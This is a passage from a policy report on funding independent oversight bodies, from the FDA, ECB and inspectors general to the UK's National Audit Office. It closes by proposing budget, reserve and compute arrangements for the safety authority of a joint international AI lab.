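The fees give companies influence over the FDA's deadlines, even though companies cannot buy an approval. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. Patient and consumer groups get separate meetings. The current law expires at the end of September 2027, and the FDA must send Congress its proposals for the next one by 15 January 2027. If Congress does not renew the law, the FDA will lose the authority to collect the fees that pay many of its reviewers, so its managers have a strong reason to reach a deal with the industry.

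The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of tax money for drug reviews, so legislators can't simply replace taxes with fees. But this rule does not stop the government from dismissing staff. In spring 2025 the health department announced that it would cut 3,500 jobs at the FDA, though it said that drug reviewers would keep theirs.

### Supervisors above the national level

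The European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the largest banks in the euro area since November 2014. It charges banks for the whole cost, which was about €650 million in 2023. No national parliament votes on this sum. The ECB's Governing Council approves the budget, and a formula divides most of the bill according to each bank's size and risk:

bank's share = ½ × (share of total assets) + ½ × (share of total risk exposure)

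If a bank had 4 per cent of the assets and 6 per cent of the risk, it would pay 5 per cent of the bill, plus a small minimum charge. The bank could reduce its fee by taking less risk, which its supervisor would also want. If it shrank, the other banks would pay more, so the ECB would still recover its costs.

A eurozone bank cannot switch supervisors and keep its business, but it might move its headquarters abroad. Nordea, a large bank, moved its headquarters in 2018, although it went from Sweden to Finland and so came under the ECB's supervision. It had objected to a rise in Sweden's charges for a fund that deals with failing banks, and expected to save about €1 billion by moving. The ECB's own fees are probably too small to make a bank leave.

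The power to charge banks did not immediately give the ECB enough staff. In 2016 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that the ECB had too few supervisors and relied heavily on staff from national authorities. The fee formula only divided the cost of supervision among banks, so someone still had to decide how many inspectors the work required.

The European Commission charges a similar fee to supervise very large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other online risks. The fee depends on a platform's average number of monthly users in the EU, but no company pays more than 0.05 per cent of its worldwide profit, so one that makes a loss pays nothing even if it has hundreds of millions of users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, complained that this left profitable companies to pay too much.

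Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023 and partly won on 10 September 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Commission had put its method of counting users in its decisions to each company. The General Court ruled that it should have put the method in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule that the European Parliament and member states can block.

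But the court found nothing wrong with the companies' duty to pay. It left the old decisions in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final, so the Commission had time to fix the method without returning the money. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). It earned more than $60 billion that year, so the fee was far too small to make it leave the European market.

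The case shows why the founders of a fee system should set the formula in law before they send the first bill, and why it helps to require firms to pay while they dispute a bill. UN auditors had no rule requiring payment during a dispute, and some of the bodies they audited disputed their bills or left them unpaid.

### New York's charge on AI developers

From 1 January 2027, New York will charge large AI companies for the cost of overseeing them. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which the governor signed in March 2026, rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive safety reports and enforce the rules. Developers must help pay for the office if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB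 53, on which much of the new text is based, has no such charge.

The companies will pay "pro rata shares" of the office's costs. If these came to $12 million a year and the department divided them equally among six companies, each would pay $2 million. If one company then left New York, the other five would owe $2.4 million each, and the office would still receive $12 million. The OTS had no such protection against losing Washington Mutual.

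The law does not say what the shares should depend on. The department could use revenue, computing power or the number of models, and each would divide the cost differently among companies. A firm with large revenue and only one advanced model would want the shares to depend on the number of models. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to make rules, so it can choose a basis before it sends any bills. If it doesn't, the companies could bring the kind of challenge that Meta and TikTok brought in Europe.

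A company that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate an advanced model in New York. The specific penalty for not paying looks weaker. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) shows that, after a hearing, the office can demand an amount equal to what the company owes. The $1,000 daily fine applies to missing or false disclosures, not late payment. The ban matters more, because few large developers would give up New York's banks, law firms and media companies as customers to avoid a bill of a few million dollars.

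The new office will still depend on state politicians. New York's constitution requires the legislature to appropriate money before a state department can spend it, so AI companies could lobby for a smaller office, as Fannie Mae did with OFHEO. The federal government may also try to overturn the whole law. DWT warns that the law could be a prime target of a presidential order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

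### When fees help

Fees threaten a regulator's independence least when the payer cannot switch to another regulator. Switching is much harder for firms under the FDA and the ECB than it was for those under the OTS. It could be harder still inside an international organization, where projects have no other inspector, but the rules would also have to stop managers from avoiding the fee by refusing the inspection.

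A formula should set the fee rate, and the money should arrive automatically. Otherwise payers can bargain over each bill, and a hostile director can decline to request the money, as Vought did at the CFPB. The formula also has to cover the full cost of the inspectors' work, including work that no project has requested. If the fees come only from hourly charges for reviews, a safety body will have no money to investigate risks that cut across several projects. Even reliable fees will give the body little independence if a legislature or director must approve its spending.

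The fees a safety body collects must not depend on whether it approves a project. Suppose the body reviews ten projects a year and needs $5 million. If it charges each project $100,000 for the review and another $400,000 on approval, it loses $400,000 for each project it refuses. Three refusals would cost it almost a quarter of its budget. If it instead charges $500,000 at the start, it gets the full $5 million whether it approves all ten projects or none. For the same reason, a fee on AI training runs would have to be due before inspectors decided whether to allow a run.

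## Who should decide how much is enough, and who checks the safety body?

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) was funded by fees, so it did not depend on yearly votes in Congress. This arrangement also let its director, William Pulte, decide how much of the money went to the agency's inspector general, whose office audits the agency and investigates fraud. On 30 September 2026, the day before the new financial year, the office's acting head told Congress that the office would get $20 million, though it had asked for $57.6 million.

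A ring-fence protects the money inside it, but someone still has to decide the amount. Management can propose the figure, as it usually does, or the safety body can send its own request to the governing board with management's comments attached. The board can also set the figure without management, or a separate commission can set it.

### When management sets the figure

FHFA's director did more than propose a figure for the inspector general's budget, because nobody else had to approve it. According to a letter from Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the inspector general sends the agency a funding request every year, and until 2027 the agency had always handed over the money on time. The inspector general's office now expected to lose 70 to 80 per cent of its staff and drop almost all its criminal investigations.

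*Bill Pulte said he was cracking down on fraud* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the office was also investigating Pulte's own alleged misconduct. Pulte defended the cut, arguing that the office cost more, as a share of its agency's spending, than comparable offices elsewhere. That may be true, but the share is a poor measure of the office's workload, because FHFA is a small agency supervising companies with trillions of dollars in assets, and its inspector general pursues fraud involving those companies as well as waste inside the agency.

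The law requires FHFA to collect enough to cover "reasonable costs", including the inspector general's. The senators called the cut unlawful, but the financial year had already begun when they wrote. Earlier directors had behaved well out of custom, and a later director decided not to follow it.

There is still a reasonable case for giving management a say. A chief executive has to balance the whole budget, and the UN's budget advisers used much the same argument in 2007 to keep the Secretary-General in charge of the auditors' request. Management may also know that a safety body has overestimated its rent or salaries, but it can point out these errors without the power to change the request.

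### Sending the request forward unaltered

US federal departments have inspectors general too, and most depend on money from Congress. Each sends a yearly budget request through its department. The president's budget must include the amount requested and any comments from the inspector general, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 5, §406*. The president can still propose less, but Congress is supposed to see both figures. An inspector general can also use the comments to tell Congress that the president's figure would "substantially inhibit" the office's work.

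The president's budget for 2027 tested this right. It would give the inspectors general of Cabinet departments an average of 12 per cent less than they received in 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service. The table shows four of the proposals, with changes measured against 2026 where the budget papers give that comparison.

| Department | Proposed cut | Staff or posts lost | Effect described in the budget papers |
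|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 28% | 157 | Fewer audits and investigations of key operations |
| Transportation | 13% | – | Would "substantially inhibit" the office |
| Treasury | 10% | 14 | Savings from efficiency; target for completed audits falls from 70 to 50 |
| Homeland Security | Nearly $22 million | 85 | Less capacity for oversight |

The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigates misconduct in the department, including in the FBI and the federal prisons. Its *FY 2027 Performance Budget* requests $107.5 million, down from the $149 million that Congress enacted for 2026. About 80 per cent of the office's budget pays for staff, and most of the rest covers fixed costs such as rent, so the office would have to make most of the savings by cutting posts. The office says it would have to limit its work in areas including FBI national security programmes, prison staffing,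 and billions of dollars in grants and contracts.

This is a useful warning, though it doesn't list the audits Congress would lose. The Treasury Department's *Office of Inspector General* says the office plans to complete 20 fewer audits, yet it also says the request maintains current services. It attributes the savings to reorganization, cheaper offices and better data analysis. The office expects to finish every audit required by law on time, so most of the lost audits would probably be ones the inspectors had chosen themselves because they saw a risk.

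Some inspectors general are less free to complain than others, and their right to comment is weaker when the president can dismiss whoever uses it. By August 2026 the president had dismissed 11 of the 13 inspectors general in Cabinet departments. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to describe a cut as an efficiency, though nothing in the Treasury document shows that this happened there.

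### Did disclosure stop the cuts?

Congress gave the Justice Department's inspector general $139 million for 2026, the same as in 2025, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The White House had asked for about $97 million, not counting $10 million from a fund for crime victims, and it asked for almost the same amount for 2027.

Congress had not settled the 2027 figure by mid-November. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). On 12 November, six weeks into the financial year, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing a draft for committee debate.

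The inspectors' comments may have had little to do with the 2026 result. Congress also rejected most of the proposed cuts at NASA that year, so many legislators were willing to overrule the White House anyway. Disclosure gave them a reason to do so and some evidence to quote, which was useful, but only because they were willing to act on it.

Other oversight offices at the Department of Homeland Security did worse. Roll Call's *Spending bill would solidify Trump cuts in DHS oversight* (2026) describes a compromise bill that would cut the civil rights office from $43 million to $10 million and end separate funding for the office that handles complaints about immigrant detention. The bill would also give the department's inspector general another $20 million to oversee detention. Legislators may value a watchdog with a legal right to speak for itself. They may also have found it easier to add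 money to a well-known office than to rescue two that the administration had already emptied.

Inspectors general in Cabinet departments lost staff even though Congress was refusing to cut their average budget. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that, by the end of May 2026, the average Cabinet department's inspector general had 19 per cent fewer staff than in December 2024. The administration had reached the staffing levels it had projected for September 2027 more than a year early. In the first half of the 2026 financial year, these offices issued 15 per cent fewer audit reports and 25 per cent fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024.

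Report counts don't measure quality, and staff losses probably don't explain the whole decline, because a 43-day government shutdown fell in the same six months. But the three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, each more than half. The Treasury office's audit staff fell by about a third in 2025, and it ended several audits early. It still issued 94 audit products that year, more than its target, by concentrating on required and high-risk work.

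The disclosure rule covers the president's request for money, but not the vacancies and redundancies that happen after the vote. A safety body could close part of this gap by reporting to the governing body every quarter how many posts are filled and how many its budget was supposed to pay for.

### When the governing board decides

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble, and its Independent Evaluation Office judges how well it does so. The office's founding terms require its budget to be prepared outside the process that IMF management controls. The office submits its request to the Executive Board, which represents the member states and approves the amount. The office accounts for about half a per cent of the IMF's running costs, so the Board can easily afford to protect its budget.

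The arrangement has survived some harsh reports. In 2016 the office criticized the IMF's handling of the crises in Greece, Ireland and Portugal, and it has continued to publish critical evaluations since. But it also complained in 2016 that it could not find written records of some sensitive decisions, so the Board's protection of its budget had evidently not been enough to get the evaluators all the documents they wanted.

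The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group also answers to a board of member states' representatives rather than to the Bank's president. A committee of the board examines the group's planned work and budget before the full board approves them. The evaluators can therefore defend their plan to people who will read the results. Committee members can also steer the evaluators away from a subject, but a member who wanted to do that would have to persuade colleagues rather than quietly delete an item from the budget request.

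In 2021, the World Bank Group changed who supervises another of its watchdogs, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman, which takes complaints from people who say they were harmed by private projects the group finances or insures. The ombudsman used to report to the group's president. After an outside review in 2020 recommended more independence from management, a new policy made it report to the boards of the two institutions whose projects it examines. Those boards also approve its budget.

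That removed one conflict of interest, but the boards also approve many of the investments that people later complain about, so a finding against a project can embarrass the directors who voted for it. A country whose companies or ministries benefit from the project may also have a seat on the board.

### A separate commission

In Britain, a group of MPs called the Public Accounts Commission decides how much funding the National Audit Office (NAO) should get. Ministers would have a conflict of interest in setting this budget because the NAO audits their departments. The NAO's chair and its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, jointly send the Commission a budget request. The Leader of the House of Commons is the only minister who may sit on the Commission.

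The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the Commission to review the request and lay it before the House of Commons with any changes it considers appropriate. The Commission must consider advice from the Treasury and the Public Accounts Committee, another group of MPs, which uses the NAO's reports to question officials. The Treasury can therefore argue that the request is too high, but it cannot reduce the request itself.

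For example, the National Audit Office (2026) asked for £112.9 million for 2026–27 after deducting its own income, a rise of 0.6 per cent in cash terms but a cut of 1.5 per cent after inflation. It explained what it expected to spend on staff, technology and each kind of audit, and which new bodies it would have to audit. On 12 February the chair of the Public Accounts Committee wrote that the committee considered the plans appropriate (*National Audit Office proposed Main Estimate 2026–27*, 2026). The Treasury sent its advice on 4 March. The Commission held a hearing on 21 April, and the next day the House ordered the estimate to be printed.

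The NAO's request contains no money for contingencies, by agreement with the Commission. If the government gives the NAO more bodies to audit during the year, it has to ask for a supplement, and the Commission approved one for 2025–26. This arrangement suits an auditor whose new work usually arrives with some notice, but a safety body that had to investigate an accident at short notice would probably need the money in advance.

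The NAO's budget request has been shrinking in real terms, which makes it easy for the Commission to approve, and the NAO plans further real cuts until 2028–29. It is therefore unclear how the Commission would respond if the NAO asked for a large increase after embarrassing the government. Parliament also votes on the money every year, and the governing party usually has a majority there. The NAO's head and chair are paid directly from a standing government account rather than through that vote, which at least makes it harder for MPs to punish them personally.

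Australia uses a weaker version. A parliamentary committee considers the national auditor's draft budget and makes recommendations to both houses, as the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit (2026) did before the government published its budget in May. Like the UN's audit advisory committee, it can make a shortage public but does not set the final figure.

The British system works partly because the MPs on the Commission want good audits, which Parliament uses to hold ministers to account. An international organization could easily copy the procedure, but it would also need commissioners who wanted the inspections done and whose own governments would not be harmed by them.

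### Working out how much is needed

All four arrangements work better if the decision-makers can see what the money buys. They cannot learn that from a comparison with other organizations. Pulte used such a comparison to argue that his inspector general was too expensive. In FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*, an expert at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used a similar ratio to argue the opposite about Homeland Security's inspector general. That office faced a cut while the department's budget was due to rise by 5.7 per cent.

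A safety body can instead start with a list of everything it might have to inspect. It rates each activity by how likely it is to go wrong and how bad the result would be, then decides how often to inspect each group. The cost follows from that:

yearly cost of a group = number of activities × inspections of each per year × cost of one inspection

Suppose the safety body in the invented organization has 70 activities to cover and wants $2 million for accidents and complaints, which it can't schedule.

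| Risk | Activities | How often | Inspections a year | Cost of each | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | Twice a year | 20 | $600,000 | $12 million |
| Medium | 20 | Every 2 years | 10 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Low | 40 | Every 4 years | 10 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Unplanned work | – | – | – | – | $2 million |
| Total | 70 | – | 40 | – | $20 million |

The next table shows what the organization gives up at each lower budget if the safety body protects the unplanned work first and the highest risks second.

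| Budget | What goes uncovered |
|---|---|
| $20 million | Nothing in the plan |
| $18 million | All 40 low-risk activities |
| $16 million | All low-risk activities; medium-risk ones wait 4 years instead of 2 |
| $14.4 million | All low-risk activities; medium-risk ones wait 20 years |

The last row shows a cut of 28 per cent, the same proportion proposed for the Justice Department's inspector general. It leaves $400,000 after the most urgent work, enough for one medium-risk inspection a year. A member state might still vote for this cut, but could not easily claim afterwards that it had only asked for efficiencies.

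These sums look more objective than they are. If the safety body inspected the high-risk activities once a year instead of twice, it would need $6 million less. It has an interest in rating risks highly, as the UN's auditors once did. It can also pad its inspection costs.

One remedy is to separate the decisions. Outside experts can check the risk ratings and the cost of a typical inspection. The governing body can then approve how often each group should be inspected before it sees the total cost. If it later wants to spend less, it has to lengthen the interval between some inspections and formally take responsibility for the change. This won't help with dangers that nobody has listed, so the budget for unplanned work shouldn't be the first thing cut.

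### The case against protecting the budget

A critic of guaranteed funding might argue that it gives a safety body, like any other bureaucracy, less reason to drop useless inspections. Its staff can always find another risk, and they will sincerely believe it matters. Elected governments have to choose between inspectors and everything else their taxpayers want, and it seems odd to base that choice on the inspectors' own estimate of danger.

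Some evidence supports this view. The inspectors general have a council that investigates complaints against its own members, which House Republicans proposed to abolish in July 2026. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that supporters pointed to a Government Accountability Office finding that the council frequently missed requirements in these investigations. Watchdogs are apparently not much better than other people at policing their colleagues. A Homeland Security spokesperson defended the cuts to that department's oversight offices by saying that the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles". Managers often say this about oversight, but inspectors do sometimes delay useful work for little benefit.

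Abolishing the council would not obviously improve investigations of inspectors general, since someone else would still have to do them. A better answer is to have the safety body checked by people who neither work for it nor stand to lose from its findings. In Britain, the Public Accounts Commission appoints the National Audit Office's external auditor and the non-executive members of its board, according to the office's *Governance of the NAO*. In 2025 the external auditors concluded that the teams that pool the office's specialist knowledge were good value for money.

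Financial auditors can find waste, but they may not know whether an inspection was done well. A safety body also needs reviewers who do similar work to judge its inspections. The NAO pays the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates private auditors, to review a sample of its audits. American inspectors general review one another's audit work, which is cheaper and brings in people who know the job. However, an office may be lenient towards a colleague who could review it next. An outside reviewer chosen by the governing body would have less reason to be lenient, provided that the managers under inspection had no part in the choice.

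Published results help too, although it matters what they measure. The NAO reported that its work in 2024 produced £5.3 billion in savings and other benefits, about £53 for every pound of its net cost. It has now raised its target from £10 to £15 per pound, still less than a third of the reported figure. A target like this could also distort a safety body's work, because an inspector can't count the savings from preventing an explosion the way an auditor can count the savings from cancelling a bad contract. Better measures might include how many planned inspections the body finished, how long its findings took, and how often it missed a fault that later caused an accident.

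The safety body also needs to publish these results itself, because it cannot answer the charge that it does too little if the organization it inspects can delay their release. US inspectors general must give their six-monthly reports to the head of the department, who has 30 days to pass them to Congress and another 60 to make them public. The Homeland Security report for the second half of the 2025 financial year took nine months to appear, about five months longer than the law allows. Government shutdowns caused part of the delay.

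Requiring a safety body to return surplus money would ease some of the worry about waste. The Justice Department's inspector general may carry only $4 million of its main appropriation into the following year, less than 3 per cent of what Congress gave it for 2026. A limit like this needs an exception for money left over because management blocked hiring. Otherwise, managers could create a surplus one year and use it to justify cutting the budget the next.

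All of these arrangements preserve democratic control in that governments keep the final vote. They can still decide that inspecting 40 low-risk activities is not worth $2 million a year, and they may be right.

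## How could a joint AI lab fund its safety authority?

Plans for a joint AI lab usually explain who would oversee it, but rarely how to fund the overseers. Curl (2024) complained in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that proposals for international AI bodies often neglect funding. One of the most detailed plans since then explains how to fund the lab but not how to fund its safety boards.

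### The missing budget

That plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank that has written two reports on a "CERN for AI", a European lab that would build advanced AI mostly with public money. The first report, *CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), put the cost at €31.5 billion over three years.

| Item | Cost over three years | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
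| Processors | €13 billion | 41% |
| Buildings, cooling and other infrastructure | €6.5 billion | 21% |
| Connections between processors | €5 billion | 16% |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 14% |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | 5% |
| Other operations | €1 billion | 3% |

Safety oversight has no budget line of its own. The last item includes governance and data centre maintenance, so oversight could get at most 3 per cent of the total from it, even if maintenance were free.

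*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes two boards of independent experts. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the lab's main strategic decisions and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. The Scaling and Deployment Board would check whether the lab was following its own safety rules. Neither board receives a budget or a share of the lab's computers in the chapters on governance and funding.

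Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, would give the overseers much more power. She considers a US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of thinking. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve each stage: before the main training, after it, before staff used the model, and before the model got access to new systems. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. Her key recommendations for these bodies cover their powers and expertise, but not their budgets.

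In some international plans, one country would control most of what a safety authority needs. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a project funded jointly by the United States and its allies. He expects the US government to make the final decisions, and the computing clusters would be in the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, shared by William MacAskill in January 2026, models its project on Intelsat, the international satellite network. The United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would influence a small number of decisions. Forethought's companion study, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, leaves voting shares and enforcement to later work. Under either plan, a safety authority that angered the US government could lose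 its funding and computing power at the same time.

*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses a different model, the high-security laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs. It draws on them for how to govern a joint AI lab and run it safely.

In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, promising internal safety teams, outside auditors and oversight by independent board committees. The four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, don't specify who pays for this work. Each company has agreed to hire its own auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so it will presumably pay that auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does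 not create a common auditor appointed by the government. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could hire a different one the following year.

Curl recommends that an international AI organization be able to do its core work without voluntary contributions. He points to the World Health Organization, which gets more than 75 per cent of its budget from them. Some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's money. A safety authority that can stop training runs would upset its members more often than the WHO does, so voluntary contributions should pay only for non-core work.

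### How the authority differs from an audit office

Most of the UN auditors' work requires only salaries and travel money. An AI lab's safety authority also needs computers to run the models it inspects, and the lab wants those computers for training. If the authority had only money, it could try to rent computers elsewhere, but sending an unreleased model to an outside data centre would make the model easier to steal. OpenAI promised its safety researchers compute, but the company's leaders still controlled the computers.

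Petropoulos and colleagues want their lab to earn money by renting out spare computing capacity. Processors reserved for inspectors would then cost the lab rental income even while idle, giving managers a good commercial reason to take them back.

The safety authority would find hiring harder than most auditors do. Juijn and colleagues assume an average cost of €500,000 a year for each of the lab's 3,000 employees, and note that leading companies offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares. EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, had only 36 staff after its 2023 recruitment drive and blamed its difficulties partly on a shortage of specialists. If the safety authority paid ordinary civil service salaries, it might employ very few people who could understand the models, even with a full budget.

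The authority's work could also grow much faster than an auditor's. Juijn and colleagues reported in 2024 that the largest cloud companies had almost doubled their data centre spending in a year. More computing means more models to test, and the safety rules determine how many tests. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, had doubled. Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. The number of rounds follows from the interval:

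rounds of tests = log(total growth in effective compute) ÷ log(growth allowed between tests)

A lab whose effective compute grew 64-fold would need six rounds of tests if it tested at every twofold increase, three at every fourfold increase and two at every sixfold increase. A director who wanted to spend less on safety could therefore halve the authority's scheduled tests by changing the interval from twofold to fourfold, and then argue that the authority needed less money.

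A host country could weaken the safety body without missing a payment. It could delay the inspectors' visas, refuse them security clearance or cut off their machines. If the safety body received a fixed share of the common budget, the host could also shrink that share by paying for the lab's machines itself. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that host countries might finance their own infrastructure. In their earlier cost estimate, processors, connections and buildings account for €24.5 billion of the €31.5 billion total. If the hosts paid for all of that separately, a 5 per cent share for safety would fall from about €1.6 billion to €350 million over three years, even though the lab would have just as many machines to inspect.

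### Fees and endowments

Curl suggests that an international AI body could charge companies for audits. He estimates that about 45 companies paying roughly $200,000 each would bring in around $10 million a year. But a safety authority inside a joint lab could charge only that lab, and its fee income would depend on a few very large training runs.

Suppose the lab plans four runs a year and the authority collects $125 million for each one it approves. If the authority refuses one, it loses a quarter of its $500 million budget. If the fee were due before the decision, the authority would still lose $250 million if its findings persuaded the lab to abandon the next two runs. With so few runs, either fee would give the authority a strong reason to keep them going.

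Funding the authority with a fixed share of the lab's spending has a weaker version of the same problem. If the authority ordered a long halt and the lab's spending fell, the authority's budget would fall too, though a guaranteed minimum would limit the loss.

Selling safety certificates would create a similar incentive. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, which proposes a lab with an endowment of more than $15 billion, lists compliance certifications as one source of revenue. Income from those certifications should not pay the inspectors' salaries.

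An endowment would avoid these incentives. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) proposes an irrevocable one for an independent research body, so that the donor could not influence the research. The paper argues that bodies inside governments are politically fragile, noting that the US AI Safety Institute lasted less than two years before the government dismantled and repurposed it.

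At a 4 per cent return, though, the authority would need an endowment of $12.5 billion to spend $500 million a year. That is more than the entire annual budget of a $10 billion lab, and the income would not rise with the number of training runs. A smaller endowment of $375 million could pay 30 senior staff $500,000 each. They could not test much without machines, but they could still tell the members if testing stopped.

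### A lab that spends $10 billion a year

This illustrative example assumes a lab of 3,000 people that spends $10 billion a year, about the size of the European lab in the Centre for Future Generations' estimate. Of that, the lab spends $6 billion on computing, including $4 billion for four large training runs.

| The authority's needs | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 300 people at $500,000 each | $150 million |
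| Compute for testing large runs | 4 runs at $50 million each | $200 million |
| Other compute | New kinds of tests, incidents and checks on smaller models | $100 million |
| Secure facilities | Separate offices, machine rooms and security | $50 million |
| Total | – | $500 million |

The staff cost uses Juijn and colleagues' average, treating euros as dollars. The compute and facilities figures are guesses, and the total depends heavily on them. If properly testing each large run took $100 million of compute instead of $50 million, the authority would need $700 million instead of $500 million. Even $500 million is almost four times the £100 million that Curl gives as the 2024 budget of Britain's AI safety institute.

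The authority could receive this money in four ways:

- **Ordinary budget line.** The director proposes the amount and can move money elsewhere during the year.
- **Assessed line.** The authority has its own section in the budget that members' dues pay for. The director cannot move the money but still writes the request.
- **Fixed share.** The authority gets 5 per cent of the common budget as the cash arrives.
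- **Combination.** The authority gets whichever is largest: a floor of $400 million, 5 per cent of the lab's spending from all sources, or the amount members have already agreed for that year. Members agree the budget three years ahead. If dues do not arrive, the floor has first claim on the lab's cash. The authority also has a $250 million reserve for missing dues and sudden increases in work.

Each design then faces four separate shocks. In the first, the director wants to cut the authority's budget by 30 per cent because it halted a run. With an ordinary budget line, she succeeds. With an assessed line, the members notice and restore half the money. With a fixed share, she instead moves $2 billion of spending into a fund that the share does not cover.

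In the second case, a country that owes 30 per cent of the dues stops paying for a year, and the lab spreads the shortage evenly unless a rule prevents it. In the third case, the members cut the whole lab's budget by 15 per cent.

In the fourth, the lab doubles its large training runs from four to eight, and its spending rises to $14 billion. The authority then needs another $200 million for tests, $75 million for 150 more staff and $25 million for facilities, which brings its total to $800 million. The table shows the money available to the authority in the first year, in millions of dollars.

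| Shock | Needed | Ordinary line | Assessed line | Fixed share | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Hostile director | 500 | 350 | 425 | 400 | 500 |
| Largest payer withholds 30% | 500 | 350 | 350 | 350 | 500 |
| 15% cut for everyone | 500 | 425 | 425 | 425 | 500 |
| Training doubles | 800 | 500 | 500 | 700 | 800 |

The assessed line protects the authority better than the fixed share does against the hostile director, but only because the example assumes that the members review her budget request. If they approved it without review, the authority would get $350 million, as it would with an ordinary line. The fixed share is better when training doubles, because nobody has to vote for an increase. Neither helps when the largest payer withholds its dues.

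The combination passes every test for a year, partly because the members have already paid for the reserve. When the largest payer stops paying, the authority gets its $400 million floor from the remaining dues and takes $100 million a year from the reserve, which lasts two and a half years at that rate. After the 15 per cent cut, the authority's funding stays at $500 million until the agreed budget expires, then falls to $425 million.

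This protection costs the rest of the lab little. When the largest payer withholds its dues, the lab has $7 billion in cash. If the authority takes $400 million, the other departments get $6.6 billion instead of their usual $9.5 billion, a cut of 30.5 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without the protection.

The combination does much worse if training doubles and the largest payer stops paying at the same time. The authority's 5 per cent share would be $700 million, but only $490 million would arrive. Spending the whole reserve would raise that to $740 million in the first year, fairly close to the $800 million the authority would need. In the second year it would have $490 million, enough for 61 per cent of the work. The lab would then have to find more money or train fewer models.

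### Reserving the machines

The table treats compute as money, which assumes that the director hands over the machines. She could leave the $500 million untouched and still give the inspectors machine time only at night or on old processors. Compute makes up 60 per cent of the authority's budget in this example, so it needs its own protection.

If the lab has 200,000 processors, the authority's $300 million for compute corresponds to 5 per cent of them, or 10,000 processors running all year. The authority could keep all 10,000 in a separate machine room, where the lab could not interfere with them so easily. But they might be idle between tests and too few for a large test just before the lab released a model.

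A mixed arrangement would probably work better. The authority would permanently control 5,000 processors for everyday work and for investigations it did not want the lab to know about. It would take the other half of its allowance as time on the lab's main machines:

5,000 processors × 52 weeks = 260,000 processor-weeks a year

A test using 30,000 processors for two weeks would take 60,000 processor-weeks. The authority could run four such tests a year, one for each large training run, and have 20,000 processor-weeks left. The lab's scheduling system would have to give these tests priority automatically, because a director who wanted to avoid a test could otherwise refuse the authority's request for machine time.

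Under this arrangement, the lab would lose the use of 15 per cent of its processors for eight weeks a year. The authority's own 5,000 processors would cost $150 million a year, at $30,000 each, and if they were idle a third of the time, the lab would waste $50 million of that.

The charter should promise the safety authority a percentage of the lab's working computing capacity instead of a number of processors. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of AI processors at about four years, so a fixed set would soon be out of date. It would also become a smaller share of the total as the lab grew, as OpenAI's promised chips would have.

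The authority also needs access to the models and the records of how the lab trained them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on the site. It would be safer to give inspectors the same access as the lab's senior researchers, because a contractor may see only what one job requires.

If one country hosts everything, it can still lock the inspectors out. To reduce that risk, the lab could put half of the authority's own processors in another member state. Juijn and colleagues envisage between one and five computing sites, so this might not require an extra campus. However, it would require another copy of each model under inspection, which would give thieves a second place to try to steal it.

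### What the charter would have to promise

The lab's founders would need to write these protections into its charter before anyone knew which country's preferred project the authority would stop first. The table lists the main clauses, with costs based on the illustrative lab.

| Clause | What it costs |
|---|---|
| The authority gets the largest of a $400 million floor that rises with salaries, 5 per cent of all spending (including machines supplied by hosts), and the sum already agreed | After a 15% cut, other departments lose another $75 million |
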